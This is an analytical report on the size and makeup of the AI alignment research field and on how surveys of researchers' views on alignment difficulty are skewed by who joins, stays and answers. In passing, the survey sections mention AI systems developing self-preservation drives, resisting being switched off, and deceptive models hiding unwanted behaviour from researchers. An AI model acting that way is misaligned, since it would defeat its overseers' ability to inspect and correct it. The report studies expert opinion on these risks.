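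Estimating the number of authors from the number of papers takes some guesswork. Computer-science preprints have 4.75 authors on average, according to Li and colleagues. At that rate, the 999 papers of 2026 have about 4,700 author slots, which would mean nearly 1,600 people even if each worked on three papers. McAleese's 600 would then be a minority of those who publish on safety in a given year, and a survey that invited authors would reach quite a different group from one that invited the staff of safety organisations.

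### Universities, companies and fellowships

Universities are the largest route into the field, measured by papers. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) compares selected universities with selected companies on generative AI, the technology behind chatbots. It divides each paper among the institutions that wrote it, and credits the universities with 438 papers on safety and reliability between January 2020 and March 2025 and the companies with 255. Safety made up a larger share of the companies' generative-AI papers, however, at 20% against 14% for the universities. New academic authors in this area are often experienced researchers from other fields. Li and colleagues traced an earlier publication for about three-quarters of the people who posted their first computer-science preprint between 2010 and 2024.

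Company safety teams are harder to count. McAleese lists 40 people at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. Half a year later, the journalist Parmy Olson published a rough estimate in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (2026). Mentat's *Safety's rounding error* gives Olson's totals as about 373 full-time safety staff at those three companies and xAI, or 3.4% of a combined workforce of more than 11,000. About 200 of the safety staff were at OpenAI. Hiring over six months can't explain a fourfold difference, so McAleese and Olson must be counting different jobs. Mentat complains that Olson's figure comes with no definition of safety work.

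Some of these teams are growing so fast that most of their members are new. Kidd said that Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling every year. At that rate, at least two-thirds of its members have been there for less than a year, even if nobody has left. Some of them will have moved from another team at the company or from another safety organisation, and would not be new to alignment.

Fellowships are the only route into the field for which anyone publishes participants' backgrounds. MATS, the largest, pairs fellows with established researchers for about three months, and most then continue into a longer extension. According to Kidd, the median fellow is 27, a fifth have no bachelor's degree yet, and about 15% already have a PhD. Of its 446 past fellows, 80%, or around 360 people, went on to work in AI safety, including some who do independent research on grants. McAleese counts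 about 600 technical staff in the whole field, although some of the 360 work in governance or on company teams that McAleese undercounts.

The supply of candidates is growing quickly. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* (2026) reports 878 completed applications for the programme's seventh cohort and 2,210 for its tenth, in summer 2026, with a dip in between. It gives the number of places as about 120. Across all research fellowships, a spring 2026 review of hiring expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish a programme this year. If a quarter of them found jobs in the field, that alone would add 500 people or more. The number of individuals is smaller, because many people do several programmes in a row. Among more than 600 past and current fellows of nine programmes, 21.5% had done at least one other.

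### People who leave

The record is weakest on departures. McAleese's list gives closing dates for only three technical groups, all in 2024: the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and a research group at New York University. Together they had about 25 people, some of whom probably moved to other groups on the list. MIRI reappears on the non-technical list as an advocacy organisation founded in 2024. Anyone who stayed through that change would count as a departure from the technical list and a new entrant on the non-technical one.

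Figures are missing for people who resign from an organisation that continues to operate. The 80% figure for MATS implies that up to a fifth of its fellows never entered the field or have since left it, but doesn't separate the two groups. A 2025 survey of MATS alumni can't settle this either, because only 123 people replied. MATS (2026) treats the results as an upper bound because engaged and successful alumni were the most likely to answer.

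Li and colleagues found that, among people who first published in computer science between 2010 and 2022, those whose first paper had an established co-author were 19 percentage points more likely to publish again within three years than those who started in a team of beginners (the ratio they report implies rates of about 71% and 52%). If alignment works similarly, people who enter through a mentored fellowship should stay longer than students who write one safety paper with their classmates. A survey of conference authors would then have faster turnover among its respondents than a survey of safety organisations.

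### When does a newcomer arrive?

None of these counts records the date on which a person started working on alignment, and each implies a different one.

| Count | What makes someone new | Who is new without being a beginner |
|---|---|---|
| Safety organisations | Joining the staff of a listed organisation | An academic who has worked on alignment for years |
| Conference papers | A first paper that the model classes as safety | A senior machine-learning researcher who changes topic |
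| Company safety teams | Being hired or transferred into a safety role | A researcher from another company's safety team |
| Fellowships | Starting a programme | Somebody on their second or third fellowship |

Different data sources can date the same person's entry to the field differently. A doctoral student who published an interpretability paper at ICLR in 2023, spent the summer of 2025 at MATS and joined Anthropic's alignment team in 2026 would first appear in the conference data in 2023, the fellowship data in 2025 and the company's staff list in 2026. In McAleese's historical series, the job would already have been filled in 2021, the year Anthropic was founded, because the series gives the company the same number of safety staff in every year since then.

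## Do newcomers judge alignment easier or harder than established researchers?

Newcomers can shift the average estimate only if they disagree with the people already in the field. Measuring that disagreement would require asking alignment researchers how hard the problem is and when they started working on it, then comparing recent arrivals with everyone else. None of the surveys below has a published comparison of this kind. They compare other groups, such as safety leaders and conference authors, so drawing conclusions about newcomers from them requires extra assumptions.

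### Safety leaders and machine-learning authors

In ESPAI's 2023 round, Grace and colleagues asked respondents to suppose that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity. The worst outcome, "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", received a median probability of 5% and a mean of 9%.

In February 2026, the organisers of a closed summit for leaders in AI safety and existential risk asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Fifty-nine attendees let the organisers publish their answers. The median was 25% and the mean 34%, and the middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%.

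Subtracting ESPAI's figures from the summit's gives a gap of 20 points between the medians and 25 between the means. But the two questions differ in almost every way:

| | ESPAI, 2023 | Summit, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Extremely bad long-run impact | Extinction or permanent disempowerment |
| Cause | Machines that outdo people at every task | Anything, including causes other than AI |
| Premise | Such machines will exist | None |
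| Deadline | None | 2100 |
| Answer format | Five probabilities adding to 100% | One probability |

Some of these differences should raise the summit's figures relative to ESPAI's, such as the inclusion of nuclear war and pandemics. Others should lower them, such as the exclusion of anything after 2100. Attendees also read "disempowerment" in different ways. One put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and thought such a future might not be bad. In ESPAI, the same person could have put much of that probability under "on balance good".

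In ESPAI, rewording the question moved the average by about 7 points. The mean was 9% on the version with five outcomes and 16.2% on the version about AI advances causing extinction or severe disempowerment. That difference is more than a quarter of the gap between ESPAI and the summit.

The fairest comparison is probably with ESPAI's third extinction question, which adds the words "within the next 100 years". About 41% of respondents gave at least 10%, compared with at least three-quarters at the summit. The summit's question still covers more causes and was asked more than two years later, but these differences seem unlikely to account for the whole gap. Safety leaders very probably give higher odds of catastrophe than conference authors, though the size of the difference is unknown.

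That gap does not show that established researchers and newcomers differ. When the organisers posted the summit results on a forum, one commenter objected that they had chosen attendees partly for agreeing with a particular cluster of ideas, and that this cluster covers perhaps 30% of thinking on AI safety. An organiser accepted that the group was selected this way but doubted that the effect was so large. The conference authors are not newcomers to alignment. Many newcomers come from that group, but machine-learning researchers who give up other work for alignment are unlikely to have typical views about it.

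### Differences among machine-learning authors

Comparing groups within a single survey avoids differences in wording and timing, because everyone answers the same question at about the same time. Grace and colleagues found that the median estimate of the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment was 9% among people who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, and 5% among those who had thought little about them.

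Their appendix also reports a much larger difference, which is best ignored because two of the tables conflict. In one, 71% of those who had thought a lot put more than 10% on an extremely bad outcome, compared with 34% of those who had thought little. The next table gives a median of 5% for both groups on the same question. If 71% of a group answers above 10%, its median must be above 10% too, so at least one of the tables contains a mistake.

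Grace and colleagues point out that people may think about the risk a lot because they were already worried, so we can't conclude from the gap between 9% and 5% that thinking about it makes people more worried.

Seniority made less difference. For several groups, Grace and colleagues give the share who put at least 5% on an extremely bad outcome:

| Group | Share giving at least 5% |
|---|---|
| Everyone | 57.8% |
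| 5 or more years in current field | 54.4% |
| 10 or more years in current field | 51.4% |
| 20 or more years in current field | 48.0% |
| Started PhD by 2018 | 58.8% |
| Started PhD by 2013 | 58.5% |
| Started PhD by 2003 | 54.7% |

They conclude that seniority had little effect, though people who have been in the field longer are slightly less worried. The median respondent had worked in their area for five years, so about half belong in the second row. About 61% of the newer half must have given at least 5% for the overall figure to be 57.8%, which makes them about 7 percentage points more likely to do so than the more experienced half. If newer people's share of the survey rose by 20 percentage points, the overall figure would rise by 1.4 points.

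The year people started their PhD matters even less, possibly because a researcher who began a PhD in 2003 may have changed field since. If so, senior people who changed field recently are probably more worried than senior people who didn't. The appendix doesn't give the size of each group, though, and the difference could be noise.

Estimates varied more by where people studied than by whether they worked in industry or academia. The median estimated probability of extinction or disempowerment was 10% for those with an undergraduate degree from Asia and 5% for those with one from Europe or North America. It was 5% in both industry and academia.

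All of these figures are about catastrophe, and the appendix has no breakdown for the question on how hard Russell's problem is. Grace and colleagues have published the anonymised answers, so anyone could calculate the breakdown. The "current field" in the table is an area of AI research, which for most respondents was not alignment, so the table describes newcomers to computer vision or reinforcement learning much better than newcomers to alignment.

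### Seven safety researchers in a survey of 111

Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) examined the beliefs behind people's differing estimates of the probability of catastrophe, informally called "P(doom)". Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly NeurIPS authors, and about 10% responded. Of the 111 participants, two-thirds were academics, a sixth worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers. They rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

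The answers formed two clusters. In the first, AI is a controllable tool. People who thought that catastrophic risks are overstated also tended to think that AI systems will have no goals of their own and that people can always switch them off. In the second, AI is an agent that will develop a drive to preserve itself and that people may not be able to control. The links between these opinions are fairly loose. For example, the correlation between thinking that the risks are overstated and thinking that advanced AI is too far off to worry about was 0.33, where 1 is a perfect match.

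Safety researchers leaned heavily towards the second cluster:

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly" | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated" | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Self-preservation and control drives will emerge in advanced AI | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |

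The statement about turning AI off is the closest to a question about difficulty, because misalignment would be much less of a problem if owners could always shut a system down. Safety researchers and academics differ by 1.6 points on it, but by only 0.4 points on whether self-preservation drives will emerge, which was part of Russell's argument. The groups seem to disagree more about whether people could stop AI systems that resist control than about whether systems will resist.

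However, every mean in the safety column is a whole number of sevenths (1.29 is nine-sevenths, for example), so it seems only seven safety researchers rated the statements. One or two unusual people could not produce a gap of 1.6 points, but seven is far too few to represent a field. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from one fellowship in Cambridge, where Field was also a fellow. Fellows are usually at an early stage, so these seven were probably newcomers to alignment. They worried much more than the academics, but the survey has no group of established alignment researchers to compare them with.

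Field suggests that many sceptics don't know the alignment literature. Among people familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that people can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. If unfamiliarity causes scepticism, machine-learning researchers who move into alignment should become more worried as they read.

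Field's own experiment gives little support to the idea that reading about alignment makes people more worried. Each participant read a short passage, chosen at random from an extract by Russell, two other warnings about technology, and a news story that doesn't mention catastrophic risk. Their opinions barely changed afterwards, and Field could not establish that the passages had any effect. The test was weak, since participants read for only a few minutes and only 87 people reached the last part of the survey. But the result is consistent with the opposite explanation, that people who are already worried are more likely to read about alignment.

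### Differences among alignment researchers

In their 2024 survey, Berg and colleagues questioned about 125 alignment researchers. They recruited almost all of them with a post on LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of the discussion of alignment, and gave $40 to charity for each eligible response. Most respondents disagreed, on a five-point scale, that alignment research is on track to solve alignment.

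Only about 40% of the respondents had been involved in the field for two years or more, so the overall result is mostly the opinion of newcomers, who did not think the problem was close to a solution. Berg and colleagues don't break the answers down by experience or employer, but they report that stricter rules about whom to include made no statistical difference to their main results. That is some evidence against a very large gap, though a modest one could easily go undetected in a sample this small. If the standard deviation of the answers is about one point, the averages of 75 newcomers and 50 more experienced people would have to differ by roughly 0.36 points to be statistically significant.

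One reader, who started the survey but gave up, expected the respondents to be more junior and less involved than the phrase "alignment researchers" suggests, and often not fully employed in the field. The organisers replied that about 80% had funding for their work and about 75% had been doing it for more than a year. They also listed respondents' organisations, which included OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research as well as training programmes such as MATS. A single respondent was enough for an organisation to be listed, so the list is weak evidence about the typical respondent. If the reader was right, the survey is less informative about the whole field but more informative about newcomers.

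Berg and colleagues also asked respondents to predict what the community would say. Most respondents did not expect artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can match people across most kinds of work) within five years, but they thought most of their colleagues did. This mismatch is a reason to distrust casual impressions that newcomers are more relaxed or more anxious than established researchers.

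The 2021 poll of safety and strategy researchers, which had medians of 20% and 30%, includes a breakdown by employer. Its organiser, who worked at MIRI, sent it to roughly 117 people connected with six organisations, and 44 replied. The second question was how likely it is that the future will be drastically worse than it could have been because AI systems don't do what the people deploying them wanted. That is quite close to asking whether alignment will fail. The mean answer was 80% among the five people who named MIRI as their employer and 28% among the 22 who named another.

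Another team surveyed much the same community around that time and got a mean of only 23% for an existential catastrophe due to AI, even though their question also included deliberate misuse. In that survey, only one of the 43 people who named an employer worked at MIRI, compared with five of 27 in the first. If MIRI staff had been equally rare in the first survey, the mean among people who named an employer would have been about 29% instead of 37%, so MIRI's share of respondents explains about 8 points of the difference between the surveys. Some of the rest may come from the format, since the second team's list of answers had 14 options below 10% and only two above 90%.

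The poll didn't record how long anyone had worked on alignment, so it can't show whether long experience makes people pessimistic. MIRI is one of the oldest organisations in the field, but the poll would count someone who had joined a month earlier the same as a founder.

The most recent comparisons come from Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML), which wants AI systems to care about all sentient beings. In June 2026, Brazilek, Tidmarsh and Woodward asked readers of the Effective Altruism Forum how far they agreed with a set of statements (*Community Polls on Alignment Controversies*). In a second round in July, CaML also put the statements to a panel, announced as 15 alignment researchers. The results, in CaML's *What is the alignment community thinking*, cover 14 panellists and 1,444 votes by readers.

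None of the published results is about how hard alignment is. The nearest concerns the claim that deceptive AI systems will be able to hide unwanted behaviour from researchers who inspect their inner workings. 84% of the readers agreed, but the panel's average was only +0.4 on a scale from −5 (strongly disagree) to +5 (strongly agree). With 14 people and a standard deviation of 2.6, the margin of error is about ±1.4 points, so the panel may have leaned slightly towards agreement or disagreement.

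The panel does not represent established alignment researchers well either. A commenter counted about five members who mainly work on animal welfare or digital sentience, and two more who focus on suffering. CaML accepted the point. Forum readers are also not the same as newcomers, since anyone with an account could vote, including researchers who have worked on alignment for a decade.

Differing definitions of "alignment" would affect even a better survey than the June polls. One participant commented that people interested in decision theory usually mean something very demanding by the word, while others mean only that an AI tries to act as a well-intentioned person would. If newcomers tend to use the less demanding definition, they will rate alignment as easier even if they agree with established researchers about everything else.

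The choice of survey statement can also hide disagreement. Brazilek and colleagues asked whether robust alignment requires intervention during pretraining, the first and longest stage of training a model. One of them explained that respondents could disagree either because they thought later training was enough or because they thought the field needed a completely new approach. The most optimistic and most pessimistic respondents would therefore have given the same answer.

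### How much is known about new alignment researchers

The direct evidence on new alignment researchers comes from about seven people in Field's survey, who were probably newcomers, and most of Berg and colleagues' sample. Both groups were fairly pessimistic. Field's seven were far more worried than the academics who answered the same questions, so we can't assume that newcomers share the average opinion of machine-learning researchers.

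We don't yet know whether newcomers find alignment easier or harder than established researchers do. The 30-point gap in the earlier survey example was invented, and no survey has shown that the real gap is large.

### Tenure, cohort and period

Suppose that a survey in 2026 did find such a gap. People who started in 2014 average 50%, and people who started in 2024 average 20%. There are at least three kinds of explanation:

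- *Tenure* is the number of years someone has spent in the field. People may become more pessimistic as they watch promising ideas fail.
- *Cohort* is the year in which someone entered. People who arrived in 2014 mostly worried about hypothetical systems, while people who arrived in 2024 could experiment on chatbots, and these first impressions may last.
- *Period* is the year of the survey. A startling new model or an unexpected success in the laboratory may change everyone's estimate at once, whenever they arrived.

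If tenure explains the difference, newcomers will grow more pessimistic as they gain experience, and the average will climb again. If cohort explains it, their estimates will stay at 20% and the average will keep falling as older researchers retire.

A single survey can't tell tenure and cohort apart, because

> year of survey = year of entry + years in the field.

A survey taken in a single year can't by itself separate the effects of entry year and experience. In 2026, everyone who entered the field in 2014 has been in it for 12 years, and everyone who entered in 2024 has been in it for two. ESPAI has the same problem, because everyone who told the 2023 survey that they started their PhD in 2018 had started it five years earlier.

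A second survey helps, but it isn't enough. The table shows three explanations that each fit the 2026 results perfectly, along with what each predicts for 2030.

| Explanation | 2014 entrants, 2026 | 2024 entrants, 2026 | 2014 entrants, 2030 | 2024 entrants, 2030 | 2028 entrants, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each year in the field adds 3 points | 50% | 20% | 62% | 32% | 20% |
| Each later year of entry subtracts 3 points | 50% | 20% | 50% | 20% | 8% |
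| Each year in the field adds 3 points, and each calendar year subtracts 3 from everyone | 50% | 20% | 50% | 20% | 8% |

The 2030 survey could rule out tenure acting alone. But cohort acting alone and tenure combined with period give the same numbers in both surveys, and would do so in any later survey. The general reason is easiest to see with an equation in which each effect is a straight line:

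> estimate = a + b × (years in the field) + c × (year of entry) + d × (year of survey)

Adding the same number k to both b and c raises every estimate by k × (years in the field + year of entry), which is k × (year of survey). Subtracting k from d cancels this exactly, so every value of k gives the same estimate for every person in every survey. In the table, k = 3 turns the cohort explanation into the one that combines tenure and period.

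Let b, c and d be the changes in a researcher's difficulty estimate associated with one more year of experience, entering the field one year later, and being surveyed one year later. In a single survey, estimates differ by b − c for each extra year of experience. For each year between two surveys, following one cohort gives b + d, and comparing people with equal experience gives c + d. Subtracting c + d from b + d gives b − c again, so there are only two independent equations for three unknowns. Surveying the same people each time doesn't solve this, because everyone gains a year of experience every year.

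The two matching explanations have different implications if conditions change. If the 3-point annual fall came from a run of encouraging research results, the end of that run would separate them. Everyone's estimate would start to rise by 3 points a year under the explanation that combines tenure and period, but no one's would under the cohort explanation.

Analysts can narrow the possibilities by assuming something about one of the effects. For example, if they assume that experience never makes people more optimistic, b can't be negative, so a measured b − c of 3 means that each later year of entry lowers estimates by at most 3 points. The effects of sudden events are easier to identify, because only the straight-line parts of the three effects can't be separated. If estimates in every cohort jumped in the same year, regardless of experience, a period effect would be the natural explanation.

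Comparing newcomers with established researchers requires knowing when each person entered the field, which for the doctoral student in the previous section could be 2023, 2025 or 2026.

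## Why might joining, leaving or answering depend on one's view of the problem?

Alignment researchers are not a random sample of the people who could have joined the field. Each of them decided to join, persuaded someone to hire or fund them, and stayed, and survey respondents also chose to answer. A person's view of the problem may affect all four steps.

The combined effect is easiest to calculate with odds. Call someone a pessimist if they think alignment is harder than other problems in AI, and suppose that 30% of machine-learning researchers are pessimists, so that the odds of a researcher being one are 3 to 7, or 0.43. If pessimists are four times as likely as their colleagues to apply for alignment work, the odds among applicants are four times as high. Each later step multiplies the odds again by its *selection ratio*, the rate at which pessimists get through divided by the rate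 at which everyone else does:

> odds among respondents = odds among potential recruits × joining ratio × admission ratio × staying ratio × answering ratio

With some invented ratios, the pessimists' share changes like this:

| Step | Selection ratio | Pessimists afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning researchers | | 30% |
| Joining | 4 | 63% |
| Admission | 1.5 | 72% |
| Staying | 0.8 | 67% |
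| Answering | 1.25 | 72% |

If more people began to join for the salary or the interesting research, and the joining ratio fell from 4 to 2, 56% of the next cohort surveyed would be pessimists instead of 72%, even though nobody had changed their mind. The real ratios are unknown. The evidence on joining, admission and leaving is mostly argument and anecdote, and nearly all the published numbers are about answering surveys.

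### Joining

Unlike people who expect the problem to solve itself, those who think AI could kill everybody have a strong motive to leave other research for alignment, so worry should raise the average estimate of difficulty. But people also need to think they can help, and those who see a use for their own skills probably consider the problem more manageable than those who don't, which lowers the average.

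John Wentworth's *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), an essay by an alignment researcher, makes a gloomy version of this second point. It compares most of the field to a drunk who looks for his keys under the streetlight because the light is better there. Wentworth had hoped that alignment would settle on shared methods and then progress much faster, but by December 2024 had basically given up on that. In Wentworth's account, newcomers who turn to the hardest part of the problem see nowhere to start, flinch, and go back to something easier. Easier problems yield results, which attract colleagues and imitators, so the habit spreads whether or not those are the problems that must be solved to avoid disaster.

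Silva's count includes few papers on scheming and deception, which is consistent with this, although until recently researchers had few systems in which they could study scheming.

Wentworth discusses what newcomers work on, and linking that to their survey answers requires a further inference. A researcher who spends years on a tractable problem may come to think of that problem as alignment, and so rate alignment as easier.

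The best reply to the concern that researchers favor tractable problems is that solving those problems can make harder ones tractable. Interpretability is fairly tractable and has plenty of researchers, yet reading a model's inner workings might turn out to be the way to catch a system that deceives its operators, which is among the hardest parts of alignment. Alignment researchers also give each other credit for pointing out new difficulties, so not all the incentives favor easy work. The reply's main weakness is that solving one tractable problem after another could eventually work but take too long. Both sides could accept that newcomers are mostly people who have found something they can do, but they disagree about whether finding it is evidence that alignment is easier than it looked.

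### A false link between worry and confidence

If there are two reasons to join, they will be correlated among the people who join even when they are unrelated in the wider population. Suppose there are 400 machine-learning researchers. Half are worried and put the chance that alignment goes unsolved at 40%, while the other half put it at 10%. In each half, 50% think their skills would help.

| | Thinks own skills would help | Doesn't |
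|---|---|---|
| Worried (40%) | 100 | 100 |
| Not worried (10%) | 100 | 100 |

Among these 400 people, worry and confidence are unrelated. If everyone with at least one of the two reasons joins the field, only the 100 people in the bottom right-hand corner stay out. Of the 300 who join, half of the worried think their skills would help, compared with all of the unworried. Someone who surveyed only the field would find that worried people are less confident, and might conclude that fear discourages people or that making progress calms them down. Both conclusions would be wrong, because the link comes entirely from leaving out the 100 people who didn't join.

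Statisticians call this *Berkson's paradox*, after Joseph Berkson, who described it in 1946 using hospital patients. If either of two illnesses can put someone in hospital, patients who don't have the first are unusually likely to have the second, even if the illnesses are unrelated in the general population.

The field's average depends on why people join. The same 400 people average 25% overall, and the 300 who joined for either reason average 30%. If worry were the only reason to join, the field would average 40%, and if confidence were the only reason, 25%. Worry was probably the main motive early on, when hardly anybody offered jobs in alignment. As posts and conference papers multiply, more people can join just because they are good at the work, so the average of each new cohort could drift down from 40% towards 25% even if opinion in machine learning does not change. Worry still seems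 to be a motive, though, judging by the pessimism of the mostly recent arrivals whom Field and Berg and colleagues surveyed.

### Admission

Mentors' views can affect who joins. MATS had roughly 18 applicants for each place in summer 2026, so its mentors can be selective, and they can select on outlook without asking anyone for a probability of catastrophe. A research proposal shows what its author thinks is worth trying, and a mentor will tend to find it more convincing if it starts from the mentor's own assumptions. If 30% of applicants are pessimists and mentors are twice as likely to accept them as other applicants, 46% of the fellows will be pessimists.

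Organisations will tend to hire people who share their staff's pessimism or optimism. This selection could produce a gap like the one in the 2021 poll between MIRI's staff and the other respondents. Colleagues persuading one another after they join could produce the same gap, and a single poll can't distinguish the two causes. If selection is the main cause, each organisation's average will hardly change as it grows, and the field's average will move towards that of whichever organisation hires fastest.

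Public statements by AI company staff make it doubtful that the growth of company safety teams lowers the average difficulty estimate by bringing in optimists. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collects some of these statements, including one from September 2026 by Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. Hubinger wrote that the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade is above 10% and that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, but also thinks the company is trying its best. Colleagues at such a company may share the view that working there is worthwhile, which is compatible with thinking that alignment is extremely hard. Hiring people who hold that view would change the average estimate only to the extent that the view is correlated with opinions about difficulty.

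### Leaving

Pessimists may leave because they decide that their employer is making things worse or that nothing they do will matter. Optimists may lose interest because a problem that looks nearly solved is less exciting and seems to need fewer people.

In a team of 100 where 30 people put the chance of failure at 60% and 70 people put it at 20%, the average estimate is 32%. If ten of the pessimists leave, the average falls to 28.9%. If ten of the others leave instead, it rises to 33.3%.

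Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic received widespread attention. On 8 September 2026 he announced that he had left after three years of pretraining research there and at OpenAI, and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". According to Chivers (2026), in *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’*, Coxon thought the industry had not absorbed the "civilizational stakes" of its rush towards superintelligence.

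Coxon's departure shows that strong views can lead someone to leave a company, but it would have had little effect on most surveys of alignment difficulty. He worked on pretraining, so a survey of alignment staff might never have included him. Resigning also removes a person from a company's staff list but not from the pool for ESPAI, which invites conference authors wherever they work. His complaint was mainly about how the companies behave, and a person could make it while thinking that alignment is only moderately hard.

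Some equally worried people stayed. Anna Wang, also at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon's view was common among her peers. Drake Thomas, another member of the company's technical staff, would give up all his equity for a 1% better chance of survival. Alex Turner, whose job at Google DeepMind was to think about how to prevent such a catastrophe, left in June but did not say he agreed with Coxon until September, so outsiders could not have inferred his view from his departure alone.

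This evidence doesn't give a staying ratio. Zeteo chose its nine people because they had sounded an alarm, and nobody compiles similar lists of researchers who left the field because they thought alignment was going well. Researchers whose departures make the news are probably more pessimistic than those who leave in general.

### Answering

Non-response bias arises when people who answer a survey hold different views from people who don't. About 15% of the researchers ESPAI could reach in 2023 replied, so this bias could be large. If 40% of respondents put the risk of catastrophe at 10% or more, the true share among everyone reached could be as low as 6% (if no non-respondent agrees with them) or as high as 91% (if all do). With a 60% response rate, the limits would be 24% and 64%.

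The extremes of the range are implausible, but its width explains an objection raised when AI Impacts posted the 2023 results on the Effective Altruism Forum. One commenter saw little reason to change their views because of a survey with such a low response rate, noting that leading medical journals generally want more than 60%. The commenter suspected that researchers who don't worry about AI hadn't opened the questionnaire, and suggested inviting 4,000 people at random and paying them $100 each instead of $50. The organisers replied that they had tried $100 the year before and that, if anything, fewer people responded.

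In ESPAI's own check, Grace and colleagues compared random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. Besides the shortage of industry staff, they found that authors with 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to reply. Women replied at about 66% of the base rate, and people with an undergraduate degree from Asia at 84%.

These gaps have little effect on the average estimates. Women were about a tenth of those invited and, given their lower response rate, probably about 6.6% of respondents. Even if their average estimate differed from men's by 10 points, that 3.4-point drop in their share would move the mean by only a third of a point. People who studied in Asia were also underrepresented, and they gave a higher median probability of extinction, so the published figures are probably slightly too low. Industry staff were the most underrepresented group, but their median was the same as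 academics'.

The trouble is that employer, gender and citations are facts that anyone can look up, whereas the commenter's worry was about opinions, which nobody can look up for people who didn't answer. A second commenter tried to put a size on the problem. If researchers who see a high risk are three times as likely to reply, a reported 40% should really be about 20%. This is the answering ratio again, and dividing the reported odds by it gives the true odds:

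| Answering ratio | True share when the survey reports 40% |
|---|---|
| 3 | 18% |
| 2 | 25% |
| 1.5 | 31% |
| 1 | 40% |
| 0.67 | 50% |

The second commenter thought a ratio of 3, or even 2, was implausible for a survey advertised as being about progress in AI. The largest demographic differences were about 1.5, so the commenter put the true figure at 30% to 50%.

AI Impacts gives several reasons for thinking the ratio is close to 1. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few people can have quit when they reached the questions about extinction. Around 15% of those who looked at the questionnaire left without answering anything, but they could see only the first three pages, and extinction comes up only on the third. A tiny informal poll suggested that perhaps 10% of non-respondents decline because of their opinions, though AI Impacts doubts the share is that high.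 Even at 10%, these people would make up only 8.5% of those invited. If all of them put the risk below 10%, and the other non-respondents resemble the respondents, a reported 40% of people putting the risk at 10% or more would fall only to 36.6%.

The strongest evidence that people's views had little effect on whether they answered is the 5% median among those who had thought little about smarter-than-human machines, the same as for the whole sample. People who have barely considered a subject seem unlikely to let their opinion of it decide whether they spend 15 minutes on a vaguely described questionnaire.

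This makes it unlikely that committed safety researchers produced the result, but the median is still sensitive to modest differences in response rates. On the question about long-run outcomes, 57.8% of respondents gave an extremely bad one a probability of at least 5%. If people who give at least 5% were 1.37 times as likely to reply as everyone else, the true share would be 50%. If they were 1.5 times as likely, the true median would be below 5%. That bias is much smaller than the "massive" one that AI Impacts argues against.

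A low response rate doesn't necessarily mean a biased sample. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) has a larger sample, with more than 4,000 researchers, but AI Impacts puts its response rate at 4%. AI Impacts, which runs the rival survey and so is not a neutral judge, also objects that O'Donovan's team chose the population by a method that isn't transparent and apparently excluded a fifth of the completed questionnaires. Still, a 4% response with an answering ratio of 1 would give a better average than a 15% response with a ratio of 2, and the ratio can't be worked out from the response rate.

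### An audience that knew the topic

ESPAI's invitation does not reveal that the survey asks about risk. Selection can be strong when the subject is advertised. At a Harvard event in March 2026, the audience's median estimate was ten times that of ESPAI's researchers. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, was presenting the argument of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. About 180 people came, of whom 129 completed the questionnaire beforehand, 113 afterwards, and 89 both times.

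*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, which Soares wrote with the event's moderator, Greg Kestin, also reports how many people agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, a statement other pollsters had used word for word. Before the talk, 93% of the audience agreed, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. If selection were the whole explanation, voters who agreed would have been nearly six times as likely to end up in the sample as voters who didn't, and undergraduates who agreed about twenty times as likely as those who didn't. These ratios are upper limits on the effect of selection, since only four of the 89 people in the audience were undergraduates and AI had advanced a great deal between the polls. But they are far above the ratios of 1.5 to 3 in the argument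 over ESPAI.

Before the Harvard talk, audience members who knew the arguments about AI risk well gave much the same estimates as those who knew little. In ESPAI, by contrast, the respondents who had thought most about the subject gave somewhat higher estimates. Berkson's paradox could explain why the Harvard audience didn't show this pattern. People who had heard little about AI risk would probably spend an evening on it only if they were already anxious, while people who knew the arguments might attend out of interest.

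Because the same people answered twice, the study can also separate changes of opinion from changes in the audience. After the talk, the mean was 6.4 points higher. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the arguments, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised it and two lowered it. Ten people are too few to say much about experts, and people who have just listened to a speaker may feel some pressure to agree. Still, whoever introduces newcomers to a field may influence their first answers.

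### When the mix of people who reply changes

The second commenter on the ESPAI results also argued that non-response interferes less with tracking how views change over time. This is exactly right for changes measured in odds if the answering ratio stays the same, because both rounds are then wrong by the same factor, which cancels when one is divided by the other. If the ratio changes, the survey can show a change of opinion that never happened. For example, if 40% of researchers see a high risk in both years but the answering ratio rises from 1 to 1.5, the survey will show a rise from 40% to 50%.

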